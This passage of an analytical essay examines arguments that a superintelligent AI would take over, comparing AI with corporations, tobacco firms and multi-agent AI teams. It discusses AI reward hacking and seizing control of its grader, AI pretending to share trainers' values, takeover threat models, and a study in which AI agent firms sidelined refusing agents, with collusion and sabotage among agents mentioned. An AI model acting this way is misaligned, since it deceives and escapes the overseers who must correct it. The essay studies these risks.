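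Suppose an AI wants to cure a disease while people remain in control, and values their control for its own sake. Taking over would mean failing at part of its goal, so the 0.99 in the example becomes zero. The AI would have no reason to take over even if it were certain to defeat humanity. So the decisiveness premise can't support the any-goal premise in this case, however strong we make it.

An AI might value human control without treating it as essential. In the first example, taking over raises the chance of success by at most 0.09, so the AI will never do it if it considers the loss of human control worse than a 0.09 drop in that chance. If its goal is insatiable, a large enough gain would outweigh any fixed value it places on human control. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", and thinks that people who predict a catastrophe need to show that developers will build AI systems with this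 fault, or systems that care far too little about disempowering people.

Developers would also have to get the details of an AI's goals right. An AI meant to value human control might value only the appearance of it. It might then be satisfied if officials signed every document it gave them, even if it had manipulated them into signing.

Tarsney considers whether an AI might simply dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about its values, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so this possibility shouldn't change our predictions much. That seems right for an AI with random goals. But developers can try to train an AI to dislike seeking power, and our predictions should then depend on whether the training works.

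### The goals that training produces

Grace doubts that an AI trained to share human values would end up with wildly different ones. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learned from photographs generate convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. Machines that learn from many examples may not omit essential things the way people do when they write a list from memory.

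The comparison is reasonable but limited, because we can't inspect an AI's goals the way we can look at a face and see whether it has a nose. Grace herself mentions the danger of an AI that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want it too.

Thorstad's evidence has a similar weakness. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and gives everyone alive tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would do this. It said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives rather than cause needless harm. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction as a person would. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine can understand what people value without sharing those values, and one with terrible goals would have good reason to give the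 same answer.

Simple systems do sometimes learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. Still, the agent learned to pursue something that had only been a means to an end during training. Power and resources are useful for many tasks, so training might likewise teach an AI to pursue them for their own sake.

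An AI might come to want reward for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores an AI's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The highest-scoring behavior isn't always what the developers had in mind. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A more capable AI that wanted high scores might please whoever grades its work at the expense of the people the work is for.

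A reward-seeking AI is not obviously dangerous. While people grade its work, it can score well by doing the work well, and it has a lot to lose from a failed rebellion. But if it cared about reward over the long term and could safely take control of the grading, it would have a reason to do so, and its goal would give it no reason to keep people in charge.

Thorstad expects AI systems to learn the wrong goal less often as they become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He adds that no known case comes close to the kind of error a prediction of catastrophe requires. Developers can't test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world, so it matters a great deal whether its good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. The known cases all involve systems that were incapable of any takeover, so the lack of a catastrophic one is only mildly reassuring.

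Training doesn't pick goals at random, but it doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want either. The premise that nearly any goal would be dangerous therefore holds only for a narrower class of machines. If an AI can take over while giving up little and risking almost nothing, and would gain even slightly by it, then it has a reason to do so unless it cares enough about people, or about their staying in control, to refuse. Many possible goals would give it such a reason, and the number grows as the AI becomes surer of winning. "Regardless of its goals" is still much too strong for an AI that might lose. It is too strong even for one that is certain to win, because some goals would give it a reason to leave people in charge.

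## The corporation as an existing superhuman agent

A large company can do things no individual could, such as designing and building an airliner, and it usually exists to make money rather than to improve human welfare. Towards the end of her essay, Grace restates her opening outline of the case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Most of the argument still makes sense, but it now concludes that corporations will very likely ruin the future, which few people believe.

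### Grace's substitution

The corporate version of the argument starts from the claim that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. One reason is that goal-directed behavior is profitable. Another is that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off, which is what coherence arguments are meant to show. A company that paid to switch from supplier A to supplier B, then to C, then back to A would end up where it started with less money, so it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent. Grace's original outline also includes the possibility that machine learning might produce goal-directed systems by accident. This doesn't apply to companies, but she doesn't think the parts of the argument that don't carry over are essential.

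The next step in the argument is that the outcomes corporations aim at will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. The reasons given are that most goals give a corporation some reason to control everything, that a goal that leaves out part of what people value could lead to a future with almost no value, and that harmful goals are easy to find and useful for a while. In the AI version, Grace's example is a system whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue, and which might profit the company until it had enough influence to harm society openly. She needed to change this example very little for the corporate version.

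Even if people agreed on better goals, they would have trouble getting a corporation to adopt them. A board can announce that it cares about the environment, but managers tend to do whatever earns them a bonus.

The last step is that corporations with bad goals could take control of the future, either quickly, by inventing something devastating, or slowly, by using their greater intelligence to gain power and resources more easily than people can.

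Parts of the argument fit corporations rather badly. Grace's outline includes the claim that nobody knows a procedure for giving an AI any specific goal, but the owners of a company can write its charter, replace its directors and tie pay to results. These methods often fail, but so does training an AI, and people who expect a catastrophe don't accept training as good enough. The two cases are similar enough that substituting corporations for AI is a fair challenge to the argument.

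Grace thinks that if her objection is right, the world would look much as it does now. It would contain large, powerful systems that seek power and whose goals differ from ours, but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the systems exist. They would cause problems that people could keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Elsewhere in the essay she imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. Killing all the customers never looks like a good way to sell more, though people buy huge amounts and wonder whether it is too much.

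### What the substitution proves

Suppose an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse because it is old and carries heavy traffic. If an older and busier bridge nearby is still standing, age and traffic are not enough to justify the prediction. The first bridge may still be about to fall, perhaps because its cables have rusted, but the engineer's argument has to include that reason.

Grace's objection likewise shows only that the usual reasons for expecting a catastrophe are incomplete, because they apply to corporations as well. It doesn't show that AI is safe. She expects defenders of the argument to reply that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough, or that the people who make them up can restrain them. Any of these replies may be true, but defenders would then have to add the difference to the argument as a premise and show that AI systems will differ from corporations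 in that way.

Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations are not smart enough to be counterexamples. But many corporations arguably meet Grace's standard for superhuman AI, which is only to be somewhat more capable than the best human, so defenders need a higher standard. Google DeepMind's standard, outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything, would work because a corporation is itself a large group of experts and doesn't vastly outperform others like it. The history of corporations doesn't refute an argument about machines that meet this standard. But defenders then can't support that argument by pointing out that machines will probably soon be slightly smarter than us.

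One can also answer the objection by accepting that corporations may be dangerous too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, predicted that some readers would find the corporate version of the argument almost as frightening as the original. That position is consistent, since we know only that corporations have not destroyed humanity so far. They have existed for just a few centuries, and the largest are far more powerful than they used to be. The objection is therefore only as strong as our confidence that corporations will not cause a catastrophe later. Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that Grace should also have considered governments, which are more powerful than any company and own nuclear weapons.

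After going through all her objections, Grace still considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", because enough of the open questions might turn out badly. But in 2022 she couldn't see how anyone could be confident that such a catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

### Whether a corporation is an agent

The substitution assumes that a company has goals of its own. A newspaper report that a company wants to enter the Chinese market could be shorthand for what some of its managers want. In that case, there is no superhuman agent to compare with an AI.

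The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that calling a group an agent is often more than shorthand. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarizes List's version of their account, in which an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A suitably organized company, court or state can meet these conditions. List adds that we can't make sense of how such groups behave unless we treat them as agents.

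List and Pettit support this view with a puzzle about voting. Three directors agree that their company should build a factory if demand will be high and the company can afford it, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

| | Will demand be high? | Can we afford it? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
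| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the directors expect high demand, and most think the company can afford the factory, yet most vote against building it. These majority views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. To be consistent, the board must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, such as deciding to build the factory when two of the three directors think it shouldn't. A company that reliably avoids contradictions therefore has opinions that we can't work out just by polling its members on each question.

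Fourie considers the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest. Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation shapes their intentions and carries them out, but only people have conscious minds in which intentions can literally exist. In his view, we can speak of a company as if it had intentions, as the law does, but only figuratively.

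Velasquez's objection matters more for deciding whether to blame a company than for deciding whether it is dangerous. To predict harm, it is enough that the company behaves as though it had a goal. Stockfish probably has no conscious intentions either, and it still wins at chess. Velasquez's claim that the members start every action could still be relevant, because members can refuse to act.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a purely behavioral test, counting a group as a collective agent if we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They also note that if we may attribute any goal at all, then everything is an agent, because whatever a rock does is optimal for something that is equally happy with every outcome. Attributing that goal to the rock doesn't help us predict what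 it will do, so the test is only meaningful if the goal rules out some behavior in advance. Making money is such a goal for most companies, since we can predict that they will sell less of a product when a tax makes it unprofitable.

A company can pass that test without being the kind of agent that would take over the world. Grace describes a range of goal-directed systems. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, followed by one that also opens and closes the windows. A system near the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a vast mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The any-goal premise is most plausible for systems at this end.

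Companies seem to pursue their goals with only moderate consistency. They lobby governments and buy their rivals, but they also follow habits that lose them money, and their departments fight over budgets. Grace thinks AI systems might end up similar because customers will want tools that behave predictably, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If she is right, corporations are a good model for AI. If competition instead favors systems that pursue their goals more single-mindedly, we can learn less about them from corporations.

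### Earlier versions

*The UFAI among us*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, made the comparison before Grace did. UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals conflict with ours. The author suggests that readers probably already belong to one, because they work for a corporation. Joe, an Apple employee, wants more money for himself. If he had simply imposed his goal on the company, Apple would be trying to enrich Joe, but it tries to enrich Apple. The author infers that companies develop values of their own, such as loyalty, status and independence, and that these resemble human values because companies and people both have to compete.

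One commenter objected that "make money for Apple" means making money for Apple's shareholders, who are people. Another doubted that corporate and human values were so similar, since companies merge with one another, hardly ever get bored and don't give each other presents. A third asked whether the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), as a nonprofit corporation, was itself an unfriendly AI. The question was partly a joke, but it shows that we can learn little about an organization's goals from its legal form.

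Sebastian Benthall took the comparison further in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He counts an organization's computers as part of it, along with its people. Organizations can raise money, buy more computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research, so on this view they already improve their own intelligence. He reasons that if self-improving superhuman intelligence is dangerous unless it is friendly, we should worry about unfriendly organizations.

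Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had told Benthall that organizations don't qualify as superhuman. He defined superhuman as at least as good as people at almost every skill, including composing music and manipulating others, and no oil company meets that standard. Benthall replied that we should judge an intelligence only by the skills its goals require, which for an oil company don't include composing music.

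That reply makes it too easy to count as superhuman. By Benthall's standard, the chess program Stockfish is a superintelligence, because it is better than anyone at the only thing it tries to do. Breadth matters to the argument because an AI that meets resistance may need skills its original task didn't require. Benthall could fairly answer that organizations, unlike Stockfish, can hire people with those skills.

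### Three opposite morals

In December 2017 two science fiction writers used the comparison to argue that people were worrying about the wrong thing. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. In passages reproduced in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), Chiang writes that this AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology startup wishes it could. He used to wonder why such clever machines never considered whether their plans were a good idea. Then he realized that we are already surrounded by machines without such insight, and "we just call them corporations". He was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

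In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He says that whatever a company officially does, it must also bring in revenue, or it goes bankrupt or a competitor takes it over. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross and another writer both suspect that technology executives are projecting their fears about the businesses they nominally run onto computers.

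The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts much of the comparison. He says that corporations and superintelligent machines both optimize for something other than the full range of human values, and that both may know what people value without acting on it. The people at Facebook, for example, know that friendships outside the internet matter, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Alexander objects to treating the likeness as a reason not to fear AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he points out, but nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist. He adds that the worry came from people such as Bostrom, who was at Oxford, rather than from Silicon Valley executives.

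A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that Chiang's argument would be reassuring about AI only if corporations were safe, and Chiang's main point is that they aren't. Grace's objection, unlike Chiang's argument, depends on corporations being tolerable, because otherwise the conclusion of her corporate version of the argument might be true. If Chiang is right that corporations are a serious danger to civilization, Grace's objection is weaker, and anyone who thinks AI will be like a corporation should worry about it more.

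Others conclude from the comparison with corporations that misaligned superintelligence would be tolerable. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay from 2015, calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also "a great force for good". It predicts that superintelligent machines will be so expensive at first that they will have to earn a living. Those that run companies will earn it by following the rules and selling people things they want, "at least for a while". But according to the essay, governments will probably operate the first ones, which would be much more hazardous because governments write their own laws.

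The qualification "at least for a while" weakens the claim considerably. A machine that serves customers to pay its electricity bill has a reason to stop once it can get electricity without them. Running the machine may also stop being expensive, because computing for AI keeps getting cheaper. The essay plausibly explains why early machines that run companies might behave well, but not why later ones would.

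A third moral is that we can control AI using what we have learned from controlling companies. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a corporate legal form for AI agents. They reason that misaligned AIs will want resources in any case, and will look for less visible ways to get them if they have no legal way. An A-corp would let them acquire resources in a way the law can monitor and govern. AIs that benefited from the legal system might also join together to defend it, and AIs that employed other AIs would have their own reasons to find ways to keep them honest.

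Arbel and colleagues don't claim this would solve the whole problem. An AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can enforce them. A superintelligence might predict and neutralize any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people in charge. The A-corp is therefore a promising idea for AIs that courts can still punish. Recommending it for any AI, however powerful, would mean assuming that the decisiveness premise is false.

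Stross is less impressed by regulation. He says that industries often capture their regulators, because most people who understand an industry come from it. Regulators are also slow. Uber had been expanding worldwide for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

These writers disagree about corporations as well as about AI. Chiang thinks corporations are out of control, the Edge essayist thinks they do more good than harm, and Arbel and colleagues think the law handles them well enough that its approach is worth copying. The Edge essayist and Arbel and colleagues extend their views to AI, whereas Chiang doubts that superintelligent AI is a real threat. We can't learn from the comparison which of them is right about corporations, and we would need to know that before drawing any of these lessons from it.

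### Tobacco

Grace's objection holds only if the harm corporations do falls short of a catastrophe. Stross uses the car industry to illustrate the scale of that harm. Citing the World Health Organization, he says that road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year, which he compares to a permanent First World War. About ten million soldiers died in that war in a little over four years, so road accidents kill people at roughly half that rate, but the deaths continue year after year. Still, most people want cars and accept some of the risk, and regulators have made cars much safer than they were in the 1930s, when even brakes on all four wheels were optional.

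Tobacco is a harder test for Grace, because the companies knew what they were selling. In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette makers met in New York to discuss new research linking smoking to lung cancer. The next month they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above "every other consideration" in their business. They then spent decades disputing the evidence. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". American cigarette sales kept rising until 1981. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public for about fifty years.

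The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than seven million a year. The historian Robert Proctor has calculated that roughly one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. At a profit of about a cent per cigarette, a company makes about $10,000 per death.

Not all of these deaths are the fault of corporations pursuing profit. People smoked before there were cigarette companies, and China's state-owned monopoly sells more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes. But the US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. If the companies' deception caused only a tenth of those deaths, it killed more than two million people in the United States alone.

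So the part of the corporate argument about goals holds up fairly well. The companies employed people who understood that customers wanted to live, but this did little to change how the companies acted. If "catastrophe" means millions of deaths, corporations have already caused one, and Grace's version of the argument doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

But the argument Grace was copying leads to a much worse conclusion, that the future will be about as bad as an empty universe. Tobacco has done far less harm than that. The world's population almost quadrupled during the century in which smoking killed 100 million people. The companies also lost much of the fight in the United States, where the share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Grace can therefore still say that corporations have not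 been existentially deadly, although "under control" is a generous description, since the courts took half a century to hold the industry to account. That delay did not threaten the country's survival because cigarettes kill slowly and the companies needed most of their customers alive.

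## How corporations differ from a superintelligent AI

Defenders of the argument can exclude corporations by revising a premise to require something corporations lack. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives a detailed list of candidates. It appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI, and it compares corporations with a paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its most relevant claims are that corporations don't think any faster than their staff, rarely find better strategies than their best member would, can do little to improve their own thinking, and consist of people who share ordinary human interests.

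### Speed

Hiring more people lets a company do more work at once, but it doesn't speed up work that has to be done one step at a time. AISafety.info points out that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and no team of chess players, however large, could play well at one second a move. Companies are usually slower than a single person because their decisions have to wait for meetings and approvals.

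The superiority premise concerns an AI that is vastly smarter *and faster* than people, and the difference in speed would defend it against the comparison with corporations. A corporation that plotted to seize power would have to think at the same pace as everyone trying to stop it. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster would not, so the history of corporations is weak evidence about such an AI.

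A reader of AISafety.info's article suggested that a group organized cleverly enough might think more deeply, or even faster. Deeper thought is conceivable, since a brain is itself an organization of neurons, none of which understands anything. Faster thought is much less plausible, because neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, while people need seconds to say a sentence to each other, however they are organized.

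### Designing an aircraft and choosing a move

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Arbital contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, when programs were still weaker than professional players. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that player, so it would lose to the world champion.

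Designing an aircraft is easier to divide among people than choosing a move in a game. One group of engineers can design the wings while another designs the landing gear, provided they agree on how the parts will fit together. A better wing then makes a better aircraft, whoever designed the landing gear. In a game, a team has to choose one move and can't blend two, and the case for each move depends on the whole position. Team members can divide some of the analysis by each exploring a different reply, but weighing the results still takes a strong player.

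Arbital's evidence is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played against anyone who joined in on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day for each move, and the World team chose its moves by vote after reading recommendations from four young experts. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

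The World did much better than the result suggests. Kasparov later wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted reading the team's online discussions during play. One of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's analysis into a single tree of possible continuations, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Computers have since shown that the position at that point was a draw. Four moves later the voters followed Krush again and made the losing mistake, although each of the other three experts had recommended a move that would have held the draw. Good organization let a crowd of mostly amateurs play almost as well as the champion, but it also led the team to repeat its leader's error.

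A larger crowd did slightly better in 2025, when a team with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The team nearly gave away a piece on the fifth move, when 35% voted to do so and the sensible alternative won by only 700 votes. In both games, an enormous number of people played at about the level of one extremely good player, and the chess program Stockfish, running on a laptop, would beat either side.

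If gaining power is like choosing moves in Go, this difference would repair the decisiveness premise. Corporations would have no large advantage in the skill needed to gain power, so their failure to take over the world would not be evidence about a machine that had such an advantage. According to Arbital, corporate strategy does resemble Go more than aircraft design, and companies often seem strategically dumber than their own chief executives.

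But stories about an AI takeover, including MIRI's, rely heavily on superior technology. Developing technology is much more like designing an aircraft than like planning strategy, and corporations are already superhuman at it. The more a takeover depends on inventing better weapons, the less corporations' weakness at strategy can explain why none has ever taken over. Defenders of the argument would then have to rely on another difference, such as speed.

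### The best of a thousand ideas

A group can still improve on its average member's strategy by collecting suggestions and keeping the best one. An educational video about AI safety uses a simple model to estimate how much this helps. Each person contributes one idea, whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The expected quality of the best of n ideas is then

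100 + 20 × E(n)

where E(n) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of n random draws will be, on average. (The video's own figures are lower than these assumptions imply.)

| Number of people | E(n) | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 197 |
| 8 billion | 6.41 | 228 |

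The first ten people raise the quality by 31 points, and the next 990 raise it by only 34. A machine whose ordinary ideas scored 230 would therefore do about as well as everyone on Earth pooling their ideas. Any four people could match a machine whose ideas averaged 120. But machines can pool their ideas too, and the best idea from a thousand copies of that machine would score about 185. It would take a team of about 50,000 people to equal that.

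The model overestimates how well groups perform because it treats people's ideas as independent. People who have read the same books tend to think of the same things. Suppose half of the variance in quality comes from something that affects everybody's ideas equally, such as how well their profession understands the problem. The team's ideas then differ from one another only in the other half, and the best of 1,000 scores about 146 instead of 165.

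The model also assumes that the team can tell which idea is best. If its managers misjudge each idea by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20, the idea they pick from 1,000 independent ones will again score about 146. If the ideas also overlap, their pick will score about 126, which seven people with independent ideas and perfect judgment could match.

The video illustrates the problem of judgment with a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The move, the 37th of the second game, was so unusual that a professional commentator took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested the move, the company's experts would have rejected it. A company's strategy is therefore limited by how well its decision-makers can recognize a good one. AlphaGo did not have this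 limit, because it could evaluate the move better than the experts could.

Companies can sometimes test ideas that their managers can't judge in advance. Go players came to admire AlphaGo's move 37 once they had seen its effect on the game, and a company can try out an odd idea on a small scale. Sometimes a reliable test makes the managers' opinion irrelevant. For instance, a computer can check a formally written mathematical proof even if nobody in charge understands it. Strategic decisions seldom allow such tests, because a company can't repeat a merger many times to see how it usually turns out.

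### Companies that cannot redesign their staff

A corporation does most of its thinking with human brains, which it can't rewrite. Arbital adds that corporations seldom make even the improvements they could make. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. This may be because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Companies that try to improve their decision-making often end up with more bureaucracy.

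An AI could change the algorithms it thinks with. It might also turn a small head start into a large one. Arbital's example is an AI project whose nearest competitor is two months behind. If the leading AI thinks ten thousand times faster than people, those two months give it the equivalent of almost 1,700 years of thinking at human speed.

This difference would help with two premises, but only if AI systems can improve themselves quickly. It would support the superiority premise by suggesting how a machine could become vastly smarter than people when no company has. It would also fill a gap in the decisiveness premise by explaining how one AI might get far enough ahead that no other could stop it. The fact that companies can't improve themselves quickly is no evidence that AI systems can.

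Companies are also becoming better at improving their own thinking, because they can buy AI to do some of it. As Benthall observed, an organization's computers are part of the organization. A company that relied on AI for its strategy could improve that strategy by installing the next version. But the record of corporations couldn't then reassure us, since nearly all of it comes from companies run by people.

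### Staff who would object

A corporation acts only through people, who care about things other than its profits. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. Most of the profits would go to the shareholders, while the managers who arranged the murder would risk prison, so the managers have good reason not to do it. Tobacco companies were willing to let their customers die, but their employees would still balk at a plan that would kill the employees themselves.

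A corporation that seeks unlimited profit has, in theory, a reason to seize everything people own, but it would need the help of employees, who are among the people it would be robbing. An AI that could run its own factories would not need their help. This difference would restore support for the premise that a vastly smarter AI would be dangerous whatever its goals.

The safeguard is strongest when the harm is obvious and will fall on the staff and their families. It was weaker at tobacco companies, because cigarettes did their harm slowly and mainly to other people. Staff may even go along with something that threatens everyone if they consider the harm unlikely, or think someone else will go ahead anyway. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies, and most of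 their employees, kept building more powerful AI.

Well-trained AI employees might object, as people sometimes do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They set up consulting firms staffed entirely by AI agents, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The firms had to write business proposals in ten situations modelled on American enforcement cases. In one, a regional bank wanted more customers and higher profits, goals that Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The researchers also gave the same tasks to single agents running the same model.

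With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals from firms of AI agents were better for business than those from single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused to write a proposal more often, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals. When an agent inside a firm refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it and finished the job without it. Human companies also sideline employees who object, but those employees can still resign and talk to the press.

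Shen and colleagues chose situations where ethics and profit conflict, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. Their results are still a good reason to doubt that an organization of well-behaved agents will behave well. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents could lose a safeguard even if each agent was as scrupulous as the person it replaced.

### Slightly or vastly superhuman

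The first AI systems smarter than people will probably be only slightly smarter, so it matters which of these differences would already exist at that stage.

The difference in speed would be modest. As Erdil calculated, language models take sequential steps at roughly human reading speed. Engineers keep increasing that speed, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. An AI like this could react much faster than a company that has to call a meeting, but it couldn't do two centuries of thinking in a week.

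A slightly superhuman AI would also have only a slight advantage in strategy. In the best-idea model, a handful of people could match one copy of it, though many copies would be a more serious problem. Its ability to improve itself would depend mainly on how good it was at AI research. Its developers could improve it in any case, whereas a company can't improve its managers' brains.

The lack of human staff doesn't depend on how intelligent an AI is. But a slightly superhuman AI would still need people to supply its electricity, repair its computers and do physical work, and those people could refuse. It could do without their cooperation only once it, or machines it controlled, could do these jobs.

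Corporations are therefore a reasonable comparison for a slightly superhuman AI, but a poor one for a vastly superhuman AI. Grace's objection is still fairly strong in the first case.

### Teams of AI agents

One route to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe is a large group of cooperating AIs. Such a group would be organized rather like a corporation and might have some of the same weaknesses.

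The limit on speed applies to teams of AI agents. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming projects of twenty subtasks each. If a fraction p of the work can be shared, a team of s agents can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one agent. For five agents, this limit is 3.6 when 90% of the work can be shared and 1.2 when only 20% can. The results roughly matched the formula. Teams sped up most on the projects that were easiest to divide, though usually by less than the limit, and gained almost nothing when most subtasks depended on earlier ones.

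Sometimes adding agents made the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could divide up the sources much as engineers divide up the design of an aircraft, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task in Minecraft, which was harder to divide, like choosing a move in a game, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. A single agent would look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although any one agent could have seen both at once, and then use up its budget on messages.

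AI teams may be worse than human teams at using their best member's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams of four AI agents ranked fifteen items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire. One agent on each team had been given the experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were 56% larger than that agent's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 59% larger when they did. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the AI agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. In a similar exercise about being stranded on the Moon, the expert explained that spacesuits already control the temperature, and a teammate replied by suggesting a compromise ranking for the heater. Teams of eight fell further short of their expert than teams of two.

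Those exercises used small, old models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger ones on difficult exam questions, and report that teams scored 6% to 41% below an imaginary team that always picks a member who has the right answer. The teams scored 0.5 to 10.5 points below the best single model on the five sets of questions. When they knew which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five sets. So the weakness is real but milder than the 6% to 41% range suggests.

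Well-organized teams of AI agents have nevertheless done remarkable work. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. AI agents wrote the proof, which contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result, compared with dozens in the first team. According to Anthropic's announcement of the model, the larger team took 30 hours, which is about nine times faster. It also used a newer model, so the speedup wasn't due only to the extra agents.

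Proving thousands of small theorems is an ideal job for a team of AI agents, because they can work on many at once and a computer checks each proof, so nobody has to recognize a good idea. Other work suits teams less well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with clear instructions and a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as equals with their own goals. Experiments with large groups of agents also produced collusion and sabotage.

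Arbital's paperclip maximizer can make perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and present AI agents fall well short of that. However much they improve, there will still be a limit on how far they can divide up sequential work. But they may stop compromising with people who know less, since developers can train that habit out of them. If a problem needs one better mind rather than more minds, developers can also build a bigger model or give an existing one more time to think, while a company has no comparable way to make its chief executive more capable.

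### Whether the repaired argument still covers any goal

The two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace's essay say that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains only a small part of the human race, its members only partly share its goals, and coordinating them is hard. The researchers do think that competition between companies could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but they expect AI to improve much faster than that danger grows.

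The small size of a corporation's workforce relative to humanity is weak protection against its power. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, roughly one in four thousand people alive. But the East India Company was also a small part of humanity, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India, mostly with Indian soldiers it had hired. The researchers' point about shared goals better explains what limits a corporation, because the people it relies on can turn against it. Many of the company's Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, and the British government took over its territory the following year. An AI with an army of machines would not face a mutiny unless the machines had goals of their own.

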